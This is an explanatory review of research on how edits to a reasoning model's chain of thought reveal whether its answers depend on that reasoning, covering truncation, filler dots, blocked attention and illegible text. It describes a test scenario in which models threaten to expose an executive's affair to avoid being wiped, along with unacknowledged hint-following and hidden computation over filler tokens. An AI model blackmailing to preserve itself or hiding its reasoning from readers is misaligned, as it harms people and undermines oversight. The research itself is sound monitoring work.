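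## Edits to the chain of thought in reasoning models

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Like a chatbot's earlier replies, it becomes part of the context, so the model can use it when generating the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, usually by rewarding correct final answers.

People read a reasoning model's chain of thought to check its work or to catch it planning something harmful. This only helps if the answer depends on the chain's content, because a model could also settle on an answer from the question alone and add plausible steps. Researchers test this by truncating, corrupting or paraphrasing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. As with other alterations, the answer can change because information was lost or because the text is unfamiliar. But here the question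 stays in the context, so the model may be able to solve it again. In many tests the model also keeps writing after the edit and can repair the damage.

### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four tests that researchers still use. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and, for each question, collected 100 chains of thought that averaged four sentences.

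| Test | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain short and ask for the answer | With no chain at all, under 10% of answers changed on three sets of science questions, and over 60% on algebra problems |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | Similar differences between tasks |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the chain and let the model continue | Accuracy almost unchanged |
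| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with ellipses | No gain over answering at once, and a slight drop on some tasks |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6% but chose the option 4.67%. It had evidently used the false number, although the correct one was still in the question.

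Paraphrasing keeps the content of the chain of thought and produces ordinary prose. Accuracy hardly changed, so neither lost information nor out-of-distribution effects can have done much harm on average. The filler result is harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues suggested that accuracy dropped slightly on two tasks because rows of ellipses were outside the model's training distribution, but they did not test this.

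A changed answer is also weaker evidence of lost information than a drop in accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing a chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet truncating it changed more answers than on any other task except algebra. The chain influenced the model's answers but did little to make them more accurate.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four tests to compare languages. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the chain of thought with a single ellipsis, citing evidence that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. It counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes, so any disruption caused by the odd input makes the chain look more faithful.

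Medical questions give the opposite result. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) truncated chains, deleted or reordered steps, and changed decisive words. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. The models also did no worse when they answered without a chain, so they didn't need one for these questions, though they could still have followed one when it was there. But the question remained intact and the models could continue from the damaged chain, so they may have solved the problem again.

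### When part of a chain is worse than none

Truncation can be very misleading, as experiments on arithmetic show. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, saved at successive stages of training. The first was trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also on rewards for correct solutions.

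In one experiment, the first and final versions wrote chains of thought for 100 addition problems with two- or four-digit numbers. Dalton then supplied part or all of a chain and asked for the answer. The table shows accuracy when each version received its own chains.

| Chain supplied | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| First two thirds | 19% | 17% |
| All | 89% | 95% |

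The entire drop of 70 to 78 percentage points between the last two rows is an out-of-distribution effect. The question alone was enough to solve almost every problem, so a model trained to answer from unfinished chains could ignore them and do about as well as with no chain. A researcher who compared only these two rows might wrongly conclude that the last third of the chain contained essential information.

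Dalton's explanation is that an unfinished chain makes the model more likely to give an intermediate result. If the text stops after the tens column, the most natural next number is the result for that column, even after the words "Final answer". This also complicates the use of early answering to test when a model has reached its answer. On longer additions, accuracy started high, fell after the first few steps and recovered near the end. Dalton warns against interpreting the early fall as the loss of an answer the model already had.

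The same experiment shows that models can follow a wrong chain of thought on problems they can solve without one. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly without a chain, but the first version had written a chain that ended in a wrong answer. When given that complete chain, the first version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

### Inserting sentences the model could have written

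After any of these edits, the chain of thought may contain text that the model would never have produced. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such off-policy edits with on-policy ones, which insert text that the model could plausibly have written at that point.

The researchers used a fictional scenario in which a model acts as Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Alex reads in the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The researchers tested four reasoning models: a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. To measure a sentence's influence, they generated 100 new continuations from its position and had another language model classify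 the outcomes.

They then inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail by expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns, considering consequences, proposing an alternative, pausing or questioning the plan. The sentences came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- Some came from another model's chains.
- Some came from the same model's chains, but from a different context.
- The rest were resampled. The researchers had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning, which they identified by numerical similarity between sentences.

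Most edits of the first three kinds had almost no effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they reduced blackmail by 100%. The pattern was the same in a second scenario, about whistleblowing. The researchers mostly edited the five most influential positions in each chain, but editing random positions gave similar results.

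They also classified the text immediately around each insertion by whether the model carried on as if nothing had been inserted, acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan, or changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% |
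| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% |

Models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones in both scenarios. But in the blackmail scenario, the immediate plan changed almost equally often, after 64.7% of handwritten insertions and 67.4% of resampled ones, so most of the difference in final decisions must have arisen later in the chain. Perhaps the models returned to their original plan after a handwritten insertion, or the two kinds of sentence led to different new plans.

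In most of the experiments on deleted or shuffled words, unfamiliar input exaggerated how much a model depended on the original text, but in the blackmail experiment it may have hidden an effect. A researcher who inserted only handwritten doubts would conclude that doubt has little influence on the decision to blackmail, even though doubts the model could have raised itself sometimes prevent blackmail. Some models do treat inserted text as not their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models continue their own text with more confidence than text from other models, and can report when someone else has written part of their reply.

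The direction of the error varies by task. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. So off-policy edits don't always understate an effect, and a result from one domain can't be used to correct results in another.

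### Whether resampling has its own bias

If the preceding text is fixed, choosing sentences from a model's own output does not select runs in which the model had already changed its mind. Apart from chance, what an ordinary language model writes next depends only on the text before it. When a resampled sentence expresses doubt, there is no additional doubt hidden outside the text, so continuing from that sentence is equivalent to pasting it in.

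But the selected sentences may differ from handwritten ones in content. One resampled sentence in the paper is "However, that's speculative", which responds to a guess about how someone might get Kyle's passcode. A handwritten one is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could appear almost anywhere. The resampled sentence gives the model a reason to drop a particular idea, and it might have worked just as well if a person had written it.

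Two results from Macar and colleagues fit this explanation. Sentences the same model had written in another context matched its usual style but were no more effective than handwritten ones. An AI agent composed other insertions while seeing the probability the model assigned to each word, and these also had less effect than resampled sentences. The researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the words, but relevance to the preceding sentence would also explain these results.

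Selection may also favour positions where the model was already likely to express doubt, because resampling provides no doubtful sentence to insert at a point where the model never expresses it. At the favoured positions, a little more doubt may be enough to change the outcome. The filter adds further uncertainty, because a sentence can both resemble an expression of doubt and announce a new plan.

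A fairer comparison would have people write sentences that respond to the same details as the resampled ones, and test both at the same positions. Resampled sentences chosen without regard to meaning would be a second control, since they are equally natural but express no particular doubt. Without these tests, the experiment shows that resampled sentences work better in these scenarios, but not how much of the advantage comes from their familiarity. The 100% reductions are the largest of many effects, not typical ones.

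### Ideas that return after deletion

Deleting a sentence from a chain may achieve little because the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score:

1. Remove the sentence and have the model write a new continuation from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the one removed.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, set at the median, remove that sentence too and continue again from there.
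4. Stop when the idea no longer returns, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

The score is the number of rounds the idea lasts. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores in all four models, at about one to four rounds.

The researchers then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back. If p(a) is the share of these that end in outcome a, and q(a) is the share when the original sentence is present, then

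importance = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than sentences that set out a plan. If there were only two outcomes, a removal that lowered the blackmail rate from 60% to 57% would score about 0.002. Without the repeated removal, all kinds of sentences had looked about equally important.

This measure has a more serious selection problem than the insertions, because it filters continuations by what the model writes later. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations state a plan to threaten Kyle and then carry it out, while the other 40 do neither. Keeping only continuations without such a plan lowers blackmail from 60% to 0%, even if an earlier sentence had already determined the outcome. The high importance of plans therefore results partly from how the measure is defined. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because discarding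 every continuation that mentions survival could easily have lowered the blackmail rate but made almost no difference. The researchers add that this is not definitive evidence about the models' motives, because a model's text may not match its internal processing.

Information can also persist in a chain without any one sentence stating it. In another experiment, the researchers gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 chains that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the first part of each chain to a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. A researcher who deleted the hint only after the model had written its chain would therefore underestimate the hint's influence.

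### Blocking steps and matched controls

Another way to test a written step is to leave it in the chain but stop the model from attending to it. Dalton did this with carries in four-digit addition. When a column sums to 10 or more, the carried 1 usually appears twice in the chain, once where it arises and once where the next column uses it. The final version of Olmo wrote the start of each chain, and each of the three versions continued from it. During the continuation, Dalton blocked all attention to chosen steps in every layer without moving any words.

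Blocked attention is itself out of distribution for a model, so each test needs a control that blocks a similar amount of text. As the control, Dalton used matched pairs of random steps that did not involve carries. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

| Version that continues | Nothing blocked | Both carry steps blocked | Random pair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
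| Second | 78.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Final | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

In the first version, blocking the carry steps reduced performance by about 36 percentage points, and blocking a random pair reduced it by about 4. The 32-point difference is the estimated effect of losing the carry steps in particular. In the final version, the reductions were 39 and 14 points, a difference of 25. Without the random-pair control, a researcher would overstate the effect of losing the carry steps by about 4 points in the first version and 14 in the final version.

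These figures come from few problems. All nine percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 28, although Dalton describes the analysis as covering 51 problems. If 28 is right, the gap between 57.1% and 89.3% is nine problems. Dalton mainly measured how often the digit in the affected column changed, and blocking carry steps changed it clearly more often than blocking random pairs only in the final version. In the first version, the difference was within the margin of error.

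Blocking only the step that used the carry did little more damage than blocking one random step. The model could presumably recover the carry from the previous step, much as a retrained model can use "actress" when "Mrs" is missing. Blocking both steps also changed digits in other columns and left some answers unfinished, so the missing carry can't explain all the damage.

The control may not be perfectly matched either. The continuation began directly after the carry steps, and Dalton found in a related experiment that a step affects the next step far more than any later one. If the random pairs were further back, blocking them would do less harm regardless of their content. Distance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since blocking the nearest step alone had little effect.

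The carry steps added usable information but no Shannon information, since the carries follow from the two numbers in the question. But a large change in a model's predictions does not always mean it has lost usable information. In the related experiment, Dalton kept the rest of each chain fixed and blocked one step at a time. Blocking steps near the end changed the answer probabilities considerably, but on average made the chain's original answer slightly more probable. By the usual measure of loss, reading those steps had not helped the model predict that answer.

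### Training a model to reason over dots

The 2023 filler test could not show whether dots were useless or merely unfamiliar. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) addressed this by training small models, with 34 million parameters, from random weights to use dots. In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short numbers and must decide whether it contains three whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 15, 22 and 73 qualify, because 1 + 2 + 7 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

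Some training examples included a written chain that listed the sums of pairs, and others had dots instead. When tested with dots, the models reached 100% accuracy. Models trained to answer immediately did much worse on the longer lists, even with five times as many training steps. Since each model was tested on the kind of input it was trained on, unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

The dots contain no information about the numbers, but a transformer computes at every position in its context. It can add one pair of numbers at each dot and then check all the sums against the remaining numbers. Removing the dots leaves all the facts in place but gives the model fewer positions at which to compute. In terms of V-information, the dots make the information in the question usable, as decryption does for an encrypted message.

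The models had difficulty learning to use dots in place of written reasoning, and needed examples whose written steps could all be worked out in parallel. They did not learn it from chains in which each step depended on the last, which are closer to ordinary reasoning. The experiment shows that transformers can replace some written reasoning with hidden calculation, but not that an existing chatbot does so.

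Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put dots, numbers in order or the alphabet before the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, but Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition. The prompts contained five worked examples with filler, so the filler before the answer was not entirely unexpected.

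Scrambled letters or numbers helped less than ordered filler, with accuracy about 10 percentage points lower. Neither kind of filler contains information about Mozart, so lost facts can't explain the gap. Scrambled filler seems to disrupt the model, so a study using only one kind could misjudge how much the extra positions help.

To test whether the dot positions also held information specific to the question, the researchers copied DeepSeek's internal values at those positions from one question into its processing of another. With 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. A chain of dots can therefore affect an answer even though a reader can learn nothing from it.

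Other placeholders seem to do less. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason with five internal vectors instead of written steps. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the vectors between questions left accuracy at about 61%, while swapping written chains lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. Vectors from another question are still a familiar kind of input, so the unchanged accuracy is good evidence that the original vectors held little the model needed. The drop with written chains is harder to interpret, because a chain about the wrong question is misleading as well as uninformative. The researchers had also trained the models on logic puzzles but tested them on general knowledge, so training may not have made the vectors useful for the test questions.

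### Illegible reasoning

Some reasoning models write passages that people can't understand. A comment on the essay *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private code, since repeating a word would serve little purpose in one, and suggests that o3's language drifted because nothing in training kept it close to ordinary English.

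One test of whether the illegible passages contain information is to delete them and make the model answer from the rest, but accuracy could fall for other reasons. The passages might have given the model more positions at which to calculate, as filler dots can. Training may also have reinforced strange phrases because they happened to appear in successful chains, so that text without them is now out of distribution and the model does worse on it. And the remaining text would jump between unconnected sentences, which could disrupt the model even if the deleted passages had served no purpose.

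Several controls would help explain why deleting illegible passages lowers accuracy. If deleting equally long legible passages caused a similar drop, the gaps could be responsible. Replacing the illegible text with dots would keep the number of positions the same, though a model unused to dots might do badly for that reason alone. Illegible passages from the same model's chains of thought for other questions would be more familiar to it than dots. If accuracy held up with those passages, the original ones probably contained nothing specific to the question.

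Fine-tuning the model on chains without illegible text would reduce the accuracy lost to distribution shift. If accuracy then recovered, the illegible text would not be necessary for the task. The original model might still have used it, though, because fine-tuning can teach a model to write the same information legibly. Counterfactual training on both intact and shortened chains has the same limitation. If accuracy stayed lower after training, that would be stronger evidence that the illegible passages had a function, although they could still have supported hidden calculation rather than carried information in their words.
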